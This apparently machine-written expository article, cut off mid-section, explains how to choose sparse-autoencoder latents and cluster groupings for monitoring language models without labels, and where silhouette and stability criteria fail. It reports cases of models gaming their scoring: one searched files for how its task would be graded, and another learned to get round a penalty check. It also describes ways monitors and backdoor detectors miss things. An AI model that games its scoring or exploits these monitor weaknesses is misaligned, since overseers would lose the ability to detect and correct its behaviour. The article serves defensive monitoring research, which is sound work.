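# Choosing Trustworthy Interpretability Features Without Ground Truth

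## Why features for monitoring must often be chosen without labels

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One practical aim is monitoring. The operators of a large language model (a network that learns to predict text, like the ones behind chatbots) want a detector that reads the model's internal state as it works and raises an alert at signs of, for example, deception or cheating on a task. The usual tools produce tens of thousands of candidate patterns, sometimes millions, and someone has to pick a handful for the detector. This is a fairly routine statistical job with enough labelled examples, but often the labels do not exist. The choice must then rest on other criteria, such as how tidy a pattern looks, whether it reappears when researchers repeat the extraction, or whether several judges agree about it.

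### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, roughly words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. A feature is a pattern in these vectors that someone claims represents one property of the input or of the model's state, such as the text being in Arabic. Most work assumes that features are directions, and that an activation lies further along a direction when the property is more strongly present. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

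Individual entries of the vector make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. If only a few features are active on any one token, the overlap causes limited interference, and it may be possible to separate the features.

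A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo it. It is a small separate network that learns from the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from $z$:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $f$ is a function that sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, a candidate feature. Each latent has a decoder direction, the matching column of $W_{dec}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the latents' values, plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

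$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents by adding up their values and multiplying the sum by $\lambda$. A count of active latents would fit the aim better, but it changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. However, halving every latent and doubling every decoder direction halves the summed penalty without changing how many latents are active. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents, while others learn a separate cut-off for each latent.

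In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a standard ratio of 32 latents per activation entry, giving 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for the larger Llama-3-8B. The loss doesn't refer to meaning, so each latent has only a number until a person or, more often now, another language model reads the texts on which it fires and proposes a description.

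### From a latent to a monitor

The simplest monitor raises an alert when one latent's highest value across a transcript's tokens exceeds a threshold. Even a single latent can give useful warning of *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model trains on narrowly bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a "toxic persona" latent rose when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect.

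Anthropic ran a bigger version while training Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's April 2026 system card. Its staff began with a list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the score of a task). An automated pipeline wrote pairs of contrasting texts and found latents to match each concept. The monitor flagged any transcript whose largest latent value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A further step removed groups of transcripts in which the latent had been active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model only reading about the concept. One of the remaining alerts came from a "strategic manipulation" latent that was active while the model searched the file system for files on how its task would be scored.

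Suppose a monitor with that threshold runs on 10,000 transcripts much like those in the calibration set. About 100 will trigger an alert, whatever the latent measures, if anything. If 50 of the 10,000 transcripts contain deception and 20 of the 100 alerts are for those transcripts, precision (the share of alerts that are right) is 20/100, or 20%, and recall (the share of true cases that trigger an alert) is 20/50, or 40%. If we raise the threshold until only 20 transcripts exceed it, 15 of them deceptive, precision rises to 75% and recall falls to 30%. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rises from 0.27 to 0.43. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial activations whose true features are known, reports all three figures for latents, counting any value above zero as firing.

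Recall takes much more work to estimate than precision. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading the 100 flagged transcripts, but estimating recall requires finding the 30 missed cases among the 9,900 unflagged ones, which is the task the monitor is meant to do.

Choosing latents is not hard when labels are available. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity detector built from latents that fire substantially more often on toxic text than on clean text in one part of the data, and tested on the rest. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, track the topic of a reply token by token. They keep 150 of 16,384 latents per layer, and one of their selection rules favours latents whose average activation differs most between topics, relative to the spread within a topic. Their labels were easy to obtain because a language model wrote 10,000 conversations on request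 and labelled the topics as it wrote. That works for distinguishing customer service from legal advice, but it is much less clear that anyone can get 10,000 samples of real scheming on request.

### Three kinds of missing ground truth

"Ground truth" covers several sorts of knowledge, and a project can have one of them and lack the others.

Nobody has a list of the features that a large language model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that established the method, aimed to find a near match for each of the "unknown, ground truth network features", but without the list those matches can't be checked directly. More data may not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For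 example, two features might have perpendicular directions of length one and always be present together at equal strength $a$. Two separate latents rebuild the activation perfectly, with a sparsity penalty proportional to $2a$. A single latent pointing halfway between them also rebuilds it perfectly, but its penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{2}\,a$, or about $1.41a$. The merged latent therefore has the lower loss, even though the true features are separate. Barez and colleagues also leave open the possibility that no objectively correct list exists, because several descriptions of a network can fit the same causal evidence.

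Having labels for a concept is different from having a list of the model's features, and a spam filter can have excellent labels without such a list. Deception is much harder to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently mark as deceptive or honest, because the label is a claim about beliefs and goals. A stick insect misleads birds without intending anything, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining opens doors. In one of the paper's cases, a model is trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favour some nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It learns to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which gets past the check. Researchers cannot tell from the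 transcript alone whether the model planned to conceal something or acted on reflex. Role-play is also hard to label, since a model told to act as a liar may have no intent to deceive anyone. The same is true when a prompt changes what the model believes, because the resulting falsehood may be sincere.

Smith and his co-authors see ways to make progress, such as changing the prompt slightly to see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes, but this is slow to do for each example. Another hope is that a detector trained on simple deception will also detect strategic deception. It might, but testing this requires labelled examples of strategic deception.

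Labelled examples may also be missing because a behaviour is rare or has not yet been seen, even if its definition is clear. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a developer with thousands of normal transcripts and between one and ten bad ones. Bad transcripts may be scarce because training removed most of the bad behaviour, or because the model misbehaves only when detection seems unlikely. The paper's results are fairly encouraging. On spam detection with ten or fewer positive examples, adding many negative ones raised the area under the curve (the chance that a random spam message scores above a random normal one) by 0.045 on average for the five best detectors. Doubling the positives with machine-written examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but using ten or twenty times as many made the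 detectors worse, apparently because they learned the style of the machine-written text.

Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, as the two authors acknowledge. They also scored the detectors on a balanced, labelled test set, which a developer with three examples does not have. They deliberately kept no positives back for comparing settings, because such a developer would have none to spare. Their training method cannot solve this problem, since a developer who trains ten detectors still has no labelled data left for choosing the best one.

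Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a reason to use SAEs even when labels are scarce, rather than choose another tool or wait for labels. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to specify than for detecting known ones. They review a comparison on 113 classification tasks, all with concepts the experimenters already knew and had labels for, in which detectors built on latents did no better than detectors built directly on activations. Other evidence on known concepts is more mixed. Mallagundla and Patel cite a production system at Rakuten in which latents detected personal data better than other probing methods did. But if Peng and colleagues are broadly right, the case for using latents is strongest for concepts nobody has specified, where it is hardest to check that one has picked the right latents.

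### Criteria that use no labels

A label-free criterion is a score for choosing features or whole models without ground truth. Researchers have relied on such scores from early on. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) notes that the lack of ground-truth labels complicates judging SAEs and lists what people measured instead, including reconstruction error, the number of latents that ever fire, and the similarity of latents across training runs.

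Three families of criteria matter most here. The first is compactness and separation scores, which are higher when members of a group lie close together and far from other groups. They are based on the assumption that a real category should form a distinct cluster in the data.

Stability scores are higher when a result reappears after researchers repeat the procedure on new data or with a new seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. An artefact of one run's random choices should not reappear, and SAE latents often differ between seeds.

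An answer gets a higher agreement score when several predictors, or several phrasings of a question, produce it. Automatic interpretability scores are related. They measure how well a language model can predict where a latent fires from a description of that latent.

Each of these has a sensible rationale, but each can reward something other than correctness. For example, the loss favours the merged latent from the calculation above, so training runs with different seeds should all learn it, and it would look very stable despite being wrong.

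### What a substitute has to do

Testing whether a criterion can substitute for ground truth requires cases where the truth is at least partly known. In these cases, each candidate $i$ has a true quality $q_i$, such as its F1 score against a known feature, and a label-free score $s_i$.

One way to test $s$ is to correlate its ranking with the ranking by $q$. Studies tend to report this correlation, but it can be misleading. If a dictionary contains many dead latents, which never fire, any score that ranks them at the bottom will show a fairly high correlation, even if it doesn't distinguish between the live ones.

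For someone building a monitor, whether the highest-scoring candidate is nearly the best matters more than how well the score ranks all the candidates. The natural measure is the shortfall, which is the quality of the best candidate minus the quality of the one with the highest score. A high correlation between score and quality does not guarantee a small shortfall. If a score orders 99 of 100 latents perfectly but puts the worst one first, the rank correlation is still 0.94, but the monitor uses the worst latent. A score can also find the best candidate and order the rest almost at random, which is fine for choosing one latent but useless for deciding which half of a dictionary to discard.

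The remaining test is a null control, which checks whether something known to contain no learned structure, such as a set of random directions, fails the criterion. This control is needed because ranking 73,728 random directions by any criterion will still put one first, and its score may look impressive without a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues built such controls for SAEs by fixing parts of the network at random values and training only the rest.

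Failing a test is grounds for throwing out a latent if the test is necessary, meaning that every real feature passes it. Passing is grounds for trusting the latent if the test is sufficient, meaning that only real features pass it. The merged latent shows that stability is not sufficient. Stability may not be necessary either, since a real but rare feature could appear in one training run and not in the next. Korznikov and colleagues say that passing the standard SAE benchmarks may be necessary but is not sufficient evidence of meaningful features.

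In practice, a criterion will usually accept some bad latents and reject some good ones, so it matters how often it makes each error. The two errors have different consequences. A bad latent that is accepted may raise many false alarms, which reviewers will at least notice, or it may fail to activate during the behaviour it is described as detecting. A good latent that is rejected never enters the monitor, so nobody reviews the alerts it would have raised.

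## Silhouette scores and other cluster validity indices

A cluster validity index scores a division of data into groups, using only the distances between points. In a monitoring project, someone might cluster activations in the hope that one group contains the deceptive replies, or cluster latents by their decoder directions to find families with related meanings. Many clustering algorithms return however many groups the user requests, even from data with no groups in it. Without labels, people often use an index to decide which result to keep.

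### Three common indices

The silhouette is the most common choice, according to Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*. It starts with a single point. Let $a$ be the average distance from that point to the other members of its own group. Next, take the average distance from the point to the members of each other group in turn, and let $b$ be the smallest of these averages. The point's silhouette is

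$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

When $b$ is larger than $a$, this equals $1 - a/b$. A point that is ten times closer to its own group than to the nearest other group scores 0.9. A point midway between two groups scores about 0, and a point closer to another group than to its own has a negative score, with a minimum of −1. The score of the whole grouping is usually the average over all points. Users typically try several numbers of groups and keep the one with the highest average, although some choose the number by stability instead.

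The Calinski-Harabasz index, also known as the variance ratio criterion, works with squared distances to group centres. Let $W$ be the sum of squared distances from all points to the centres of their own groups. Let $B$ be the sum of squared distances from the group centres to the centre of the whole dataset, with each group counted once per member. For $N$ points in $K$ groups,

$$CH = \frac{B/(K-1)}{W/(N-K)}$$

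and higher values are better. For the Davies-Bouldin index, lower values are better. It takes each pair of groups, adds the average distances of their members to their own centres, and divides by the distance between the two centres. Each group keeps its largest ratio, and the index is the average of these.

All three indices suit round, compact groups. Calinski-Harabasz and Davies-Bouldin describe a group by its centre and the spread around it, which describes long or curved groups poorly. The silhouette doesn't use centres, but a long thin group still gets a large $a$ because its ends are far apart, even if a wide gap surrounds it. This matters for activations because if a feature is a direction and varies in strength, its examples will spread out along a line. An activation can also carry several features at once, but these clusterings put it in only one group.

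### A fine distinction next to a coarse one

Suppose we have the same large number of points at each of −0.25, 0.25, 1.75, 2.25, 19.75 and 20.25. They form three groups, centered at 0, 2 and 20. The group at 0 might represent honest replies to customers, the group at 2 deceptive ones, and the group at 20 computer code.

Take a point at 0.25. Half of its group shares its position and the other half is 0.5 away, so $a$ is 0.25. The average distance to the group around 2 is 1.75, which gives $s = 1.5/1.75$, or 0.857. If we merge the groups at 0 and 2, $a$ rises to 1, but the nearest other group is now the code, so $b$ rises to 19.75 and the silhouette to 0.949. The same calculation for every position gives:

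| Position | $a$, three groups | $b$, three groups | $s$, three groups | $a$, merged | $b$, merged | $s$, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.889 | 1.25 | 20.25 | 0.938 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.857 | 1.00 | 19.75 | 0.949 |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.857 | 1.00 | 18.25 | 0.945 |
| 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.889 | 1.25 | 17.75 | 0.930 |
| 19.75 | 0.25 | 17.75 | 0.986 | 0.25 | 18.75 | 0.987 |
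| 20.25 | 0.25 | 18.25 | 0.986 | 0.25 | 19.25 | 0.987 |
| Mean | | | 0.911 | | | 0.956 |

The merged grouping wins, although the gap between honest and deceptive replies is three times as wide as either group. For the four lower positions, merging makes the average $a$ 4.5 times larger, but it makes the average $b$ 9.5 times larger because it removes the nearby group from the comparison. (Six groups, one per position, would score a perfect 1, but only because the example stacks points exactly on top of each other. Spreading the points out a little removes that solution and leaves the merged grouping ahead of the three groups.)

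The result also depends on the position of the code, which is irrelevant to how the replies differ. If we move the code from 20 to 8, the three groups score 0.90 and the merged version 0.88, so the order reverses even though the replies haven't changed. For a monitor that needs to tell deceptive replies from honest ones, it would make sense to leave out the code and cluster only the customer replies. But the silhouette isn't defined for a single group, so there would be no merged score to compare with, and the user would need a threshold or a null control to decide whether the split is real.

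Davies-Bouldin, for which lower is better, also favours merging, with 0.07 for the merged version and 0.18 for the three groups. Calinski-Harabasz strongly favours the three groups. With 100 points at each position, they score about 386,000 and the merged version about 66,000, because merging increases $W$ almost twelvefold and hardly changes $B$, which comes mostly from the distant code.

### How often the indices choose well

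*Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena, 2022) tests indices severely by searching for the grouping that maximises each one and comparing it with groupings made by experts. Many of the indices favour groupings that match expert knowledge quite poorly. In practice, an index is usually only used to choose among candidates from a reasonable algorithm, which should be easier.

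Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, tested 26 indices on this more usual task. They generated 16,177 datasets with 2 to 50 groups in 2 to 200 dimensions, some with overlapping groups, unequal sizes or background noise. Each point's true group was the distribution that generated it. They used eight clustering algorithms to produce candidate groupings with different numbers of groups. They ranked the candidates using six measures together that compare a grouping with the truth, then ranked them again with each index, which doesn't use the truth. For each index, they counted how often the best candidate in the first ranking also came first in the second, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings over all candidates.

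The silhouette and Calinski-Harabasz indices each put the best candidate first in 57% of cases, and Davies-Bouldin did so in 48%. Their mean rank correlations were 0.69, 0.66 and 0.32, respectively. The percentages understate performance a little, since choosing a nearly perfect candidate counts as a failure, but the correlations have problems too. In one dataset, the Ratkowsky-Lance index had a correlation of 0.93 with the truth, although it mostly tracked the number of groups.

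The evidence favours the indices when the groups are compact and well separated. On an older collection of 972 such datasets, the silhouette ranked the best candidate first in 80% of cases and Calinski-Harabasz did so in 83%. Within the new collection, the silhouette's mean correlation was 0.79 for compact groups and 0.59 for spread-out ones. In *Canonical Correlation Patterns for Validating Clustering of Multivariate Time Series*, Degen, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) grouped periods of time by how strongly several measurements moved together. They found that the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin tracked the known truth well, even with many observations missing. However, they had defined the target patterns to contrast as much as possible, so these conditions were also favourable.

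Part of the 2025 benchmark resembles the six-position example. Simpson and colleagues took the true grouping and made worse candidates by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. The silhouette ranked the true grouping above every merged version in only 75% of cases, compared with 74% for Davies-Bouldin and 90% for Calinski-Harabasz. When the worse candidates came from splitting true groups, the silhouette was right 91% of the time. It therefore seems more likely to favor wrongly merged groups than wrongly split ones, at least for the low-dimensional Gaussian groups in the merging test. Calinski-Harabasz can instead favor too many groups. On one dataset with two true groups, it ranked the candidates sensibly up to 13 groups, but after that its score improved with every further split.

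The clustering algorithm mattered more than the properties of the data. The silhouette had the highest mean correlation of all 26 indices on k-means results, but came seventh for single linkage, which builds groups by joining nearest neighbours. Davies-Bouldin's mean correlation ranged from 0.76 with one algorithm to about zero with another. Simpson and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend an index without considering the data and the algorithm. This advice is hard to follow fully because, as they acknowledge, users know the algorithm but can't observe overlap, noise or balance in unlabelled data. They suggest using several of the better indices together. For the six positions, a majority of the three indices above would still favour merging the honest and deceptive replies.

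The benchmark is also somewhat easier than choosing groups of activations. All its groups were round, and the researchers dropped 11.5% of the candidate sets because no candidate in them was close enough to the true grouping. Dropping them is a fair way to judge an index, which can't pick a good grouping when no candidate is good. But someone with unlabelled activations can't tell which sets to drop, and the index will still rank one of the bad candidates first.

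### Groups of very different sizes

The plain average of silhouette scores gives every point the same weight, so large groups dominate it. Pavlopoulos and his co-authors generated four groups of 100 points, two of which overlapped, and got an average silhouette of 0.623. When they added 5,000 points to a group far from the others, the average rose by 41%, although the overlap had not changed. Averaging first within each group and then across groups (macro-averaging) kept the score steady. In another test, with three groups of 100 points and one of 2,300, the plain average peaked at the wrong number of groups and the macro-average at the right one. Both peaked at the right number when all four groups had 100 points.

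Rare behaviours have little effect on the usual silhouette score, which averages over all transcripts. If 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception, their silhouettes could all fall from 1 to 0 and the score would drop by only 0.005. A macro-average over two groups, which averages within each group and then across them, would drop by 0.5. But macro-averaging also gives a small group of noisy outliers as much influence as a small group of deceptive transcripts.

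*Composite Silhouette* (Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) combines the two averages instead of choosing between them. The method clusters many random subsamples, calculates both averages for each, and always gives more weight to the larger one, by an amount that depends on how much they differ. For example, if the usual average is 0.8, the macro-average is 0.4, and this is the biggest difference in any subsample, the usual average gets a weight of 0.88 and the combined score is 0.75. Semoglou and colleagues report that the method recovered the true number of groups better overall than a broad range of existing indices. For a monitor, though, this weighting may be a drawback. The usual average is larger when the big groups are well separated and the small ones are not, so a badly separated rare group would count for less.

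Simpson and colleagues found that uneven group sizes hardly changed the ranking of the indices. But none of their groups was smaller than a tenth of the average size, a far milder imbalance than a group of 50 transcripts in 10,000.

### High-dimensional and learned spaces

Distances can become uninformative in high dimensions. *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (Wang and Ye, 2024) uses a known result that, under certain conditions, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance from a point approaches 1 as dimensions are added. The ratio $b/a$ then also approaches 1, so every silhouette approaches 0.

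Powell (2022, *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*) argues that high dimensionality harms cluster validity indices less than people fear. An index with low scores is still useful if the correct number of groups scores visibly better than one group more or fewer. Powell measured this difference for 24 indices in 5 to 350 dimensions. With well-separated Gaussian groups, the difference for all but one index stayed stable or grew as dimensionality increased, and many indices were also robust to noise.

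The two results are compatible, because in Powell's main tests each added dimension also helped to separate the groups. For a single feature in a language model, added dimensions may mostly contribute noise. Suppose two groups lie ten standard deviations apart along one direction, and all other directions contain only noise of the same size. A threshold halfway between the groups would put fewer than one point in a million on the wrong side. In two dimensions the silhouette would be about 0.8. In the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma-2-2B activation, a typical distance within a group is $\sqrt{2 \times 2304} \approx 67.9$, and between groups it is $\sqrt{2 \times 2304 + 100} \approx 68.6$. The silhouette falls to about 0.01, although the same threshold separates the groups just as well. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which probably makes the effect smaller, but a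 low silhouette is still weak evidence against a feature.

*Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) reports low silhouette scores, between 0.003 and 0.075, for clusters of 768-dimensional embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens. The researchers use these scores only to compare sources of embeddings, not as evidence that the clusters are well separated.

That comparison can favor the worse grouping. Suppose one network's groups are so far apart that correctly assigned points score 0.98, but 1% of the points are in the wrong group. The average score will be about 0.96. Another network's groups are closer together, and every point is in the right group, but the average is 0.87. The first network scores higher, despite its errors, because its groups are farther apart. Wang and Ye prove more generally that an index can rank groupings correctly within each of two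 spaces but incorrectly when each grouping is scored in its own space. More data doesn't necessarily fix this.

The activations of two layers are different spaces in this sense, and so are the latents of two SAEs trained with different seeds. It is safer to score all candidate groupings in one fixed space, but that space has to be chosen. Wang and Ye score every grouping in every available space, look for spaces that produce similar rankings, and combine the scores from those. In their experiments, this matched the true labels better than the usual practice did. The comparison in *LASA* (2026) is easier because it applies two known groupings, by language and by meaning, to the same activations at each layer. The two silhouettes can be compared fairly within a layer, but the groups come from existing labels, and the index only measures how well separated they are.

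In biology, *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* also finds silhouette-based scores unreliable for judging methods that combine cell data from different experiments into one learned embedding.

### Flagging poisoned training data

The clearest test of an index on activations comes from computer security. An attacker can add pictures of stop signs with a sticker, labeled as speed limits, to a training set. The trained network then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that real and poisoned examples should produce different activations, because the network reaches the label "speed limit" in different ways for each. For each label, they collected the activations of the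 last hidden layer, reduced them to ten dimensions, and split them into two groups with k-means.

The researchers had planted the poison themselves, so they could check whether k-means had put each example in the right cluster. It separated poisoned from clean examples with nearly 100% accuracy on handwritten digits, and with 100% on road signs and film reviews. But k-means also splits a clean class in two, so a defender still has to decide whether a split indicates poison. The silhouette score was one of the methods the researchers tried for this. Across ten classes, the score ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 with poison and from 0.07 to 0.11 without. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.10 would have caught a ninth but flagged three clean classes.

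Even the lower threshold misses one poisoned class, which contained warning signs. K-means separated the poisoned examples in this class perfectly, but the silhouette score did not reflect this, since it was 0.09 both with and without poison.

Chen and colleagues preferred to test a suspicious group by retraining the network without it and checking how the new network classified it. They divided the number of examples assigned to their original label by the number assigned to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The test needs no list of poisoned examples, but it requires another training run and relies on the class labels in the training set.

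Later work found harder cases for the silhouette test. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers leave poisoned and clean activations poorly separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the test to backdoors that exist in networks nobody has poisoned. Image sets with and without backdoor examples had overlapping scores, and many of the clean sets had some of the highest scores.

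It's also unclear how far the good results would carry over to language models. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it, the activations still split by whether an image was poisoned, not by digit. They suspect this was because training had never required the network to tell those digits apart. A language model has to represent topic, style and much else to predict text, so the largest split in its activations could easily reflect one of those instead of the poison.

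### Other uses, with few checks against labels

Most other studies that cluster a model's internal vectors use weaker checks or none. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) grouped the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a sequence) of two protein models. The silhouette score peaked at three groups for one model and at two for the other. Three groups scored almost as well for the second model, and the researchers chose three after inspecting the groups because their functions were easier to interpret. A statistical test confirmed that the groups were distinct, but the researchers had no independent list of head types to compare them with.

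*A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) used known accusatory phrases as partial labels. Silhouette scores were low for embeddings from the language model LLaMA, which the researchers attributed partly to distances becoming too similar. They therefore also counted how many of the known phrases fell into a single cluster. Several settings with RoBERTa embeddings put more than half of the phrases in one cluster. This check is easy to run and probably a good one for a monitor, since even a few known examples can show whether a cluster is related to the behaviour of interest.

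A null control doesn't require labels. *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* (2026) clustered word vectors for a small constructed language, using the silhouette score to choose how strict the grouping should be, and obtained scores of about 0.26. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same clustering algorithm 30 times on random vectors for 108 words.

None of these studies used an index to choose SAE latents and then checked the choice against labels. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) did compare clusters with latents. It grouped tokens by how parts of a language model respond to slight changes in the data, which produced 510 clusters. The researchers then ran the small model Pythia-70M on the text around these tokens and counted one of its SAE latents as a match if it fired on at least 80% of a cluster's tokens. About half of the clusters (259) had a match, and most of the matched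 latents fired on less than 5% of the tokens in randomly chosen other clusters. This agreement is well above chance, but it is between two methods that both work without labels. The 251 clusters without a match could be patterns that the SAE missed or artefacts of the clustering, and the comparison can't distinguish between them.

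## Choosing the number of clusters by stability

Stability is another way to choose the number of groups, $k$. Unlike the silhouette and similar indices, it makes no direct assumption about the groups' shape. Someone clustering 10,000 activations can repeat the clustering on different subsets and keep the $k$ that gives the most consistent results.

### The procedure

Most versions follow a recipe from *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010). For each candidate $k$, the user makes many altered copies of the data, usually by drawing random subsets, and clusters each copy into $k$ groups. The user then measures how much each pair of groupings differs and averages the results. Finally, the user keeps the $k$ with the lowest average.

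One common measure of difference is the minimal matching distance. The numbering of groups is arbitrary, so the user renumbers one grouping to match the other as well as possible, then counts the share of points that are still in different groups. Two subsets also contain different points. With k-means this is easy to handle, because each grouping has a set of centres and any new point can join the nearest one. If $C_k(S)$ is the grouping from a sample $S$ of $n$ points and $d$ is the distance, the instability is the expected distance for two independent samples:

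$$\text{Instab}(k,n) = \mathbb{E}\; d\big(C_k(S),\, C_k(S')\big)$$

Very small subsets can destroy the groups, while subsets that contain nearly the whole dataset will agree trivially. Instability also tends to rise with $k$ even in data without any groups, which favours small values of $k$. A common correction divides the instability by that of a null control, such as the same data with each coordinate shuffled separately. Von Luxburg knew of no convincing comparison of these versions of the method, and reports that the correction often made no difference.

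The usual argument for the method uses an example in which only the correct number of clusters is stable, with four equal groups at the corners of a square. With $k=4$, every sample gives the same four groups. With $k=5$, the algorithm has to split one of them, and which one depends on the sample. With $k=2$, it can divide the square horizontally or vertically, and this also depends on the sample. But if we stretch the square into a rectangle, one way of dividing it into two becomes clearly better, and every large sample will give that division. $k=2$ is then stable too, even though there are still four groups.

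### When every large sample gives the same answer

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), turned this observation into a theorem. It covers algorithms that minimise a cost. For k-means, the cost of a set of centres is the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre:

$$R(c_1,\dots,c_k) = \mathbb{E}\,\min_{j}\lVert x - c_j\rVert^2$$

The theorem has three assumptions. First, the algorithm always finds the grouping with the lowest cost on its sample. Second, as samples grow, the cost of that grouping on the full distribution converges in probability to the lowest possible cost. Third, the full distribution has a unique best grouping $C^*$, and any grouping with nearly the lowest cost is nearly the same as $C^*$. Under these assumptions, the instability goes to zero as $n$ grows.

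The proof is short. Pick a small distance $\eta$ and a small probability $\delta$. Because the best grouping is unique, there is some margin $\varepsilon$ such that every grouping with a cost within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is within $\eta$ of $C^*$. A large enough sample gives a grouping within that margin with probability at least $1-\delta$. The expected distance from a sample's grouping to $C^*$ is therefore at most $\eta + \delta$, since no distance exceeds 1. Two samples' groupings can't be farther apart than the sum of their distances to $C^*$, so

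$$\text{Instab}(k,n) \le 2(\eta + \delta)$$

We can make both numbers as small as we like by taking a large enough sample. The proof holds whether or not $k$ is the right number of groups.

Ben-David and his co-authors also proved that the disagreement between samples never disappears when two conditions hold. The first is that the distribution has a symmetry, such as a mirror image that preserves all distances and probabilities. The second is that there are finitely many best groupings and the symmetry turns each of them into a different grouping. Every sample then has an equally likely mirror image, which leads to the mirrored answer. For example, if the data are uniform on the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, k-means with $k=3$ has two equally good sets of centres, at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14. Moving a little probability from one interval to the other breaks the tie and makes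 $k=3$ stable, although there are still two groups.

Exact symmetry is rare in real data, so Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability doesn't show whether a number of clusters is meaningful, and that its successes are exceptions. In one of their examples, the data are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and have no groups. K-means still has a unique best solution for every $k$, which is $k$ intervals of equal length, so every $k$ is stable.

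### Three groups at 0, 2 and 20

Take three equally large groups centred at 0, 2 and 20 again, but this time spread the points of each evenly over an interval of width 0.5. As before, the groups might be honest replies, deceptive replies and computer code. The k-means costs are easy to calculate:

| $k$ | Best grouping | Cost | Best different grouping | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 2 together, 20 alone | 0.69 | 0 alone, 2 and 20 together | 54.02 |
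| 3 | Three separate groups | 0.021 | 0 and 2 together, 20 split | 0.68 |
| 4 | One group split, the other two whole | 0.0156 | The same with another group split | 0.0156 |
| 4, group at 20 widened to 0.55 | Group at 20 split | 0.0160 | Group at 0 or 2 split | 0.0171 |

Both $k=2$ and $k=3$ have a unique best grouping by a wide margin, so both are stable. We can't tell from the stability score that $k=2$ has merged the honest and deceptive replies.

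At $k=4$ there is a three-way tie over which of the identical groups to split. Each is equally likely to be split in a random sample, so two samples will split different groups two times out of three. A third of all points are then mismatched even after the best renumbering, so the instability settles at about 0.22. The symmetry theorem doesn't apply because the distribution as a whole has no mirror symmetry. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues could only conjecture that any tie causes instability, but von Luxburg's overview presents this as a proved result for k-means.

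Widening the group at 20 by a tenth removes the tie. With a large enough sample, clustering will now always split that group, so $k=4$ becomes stable as well. The closer the objective values of the competing splits, the larger the sample must be. With 100 points in each group, clustering will still quite often split one of the narrower groups by chance, while with 10,000 it practically never will. Disagreement at $k=4$ could therefore come from a true tie, which persists with any amount of data, or from a near-tie that more data would settle. A single experiment may not distinguish between them.

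As the example shows, repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer because it scores best on the objective, so agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Resampling protects against mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but a mistake caused by the objective, such as the merged SAE latent, will recur every time.

### How quickly the disagreement shrinks

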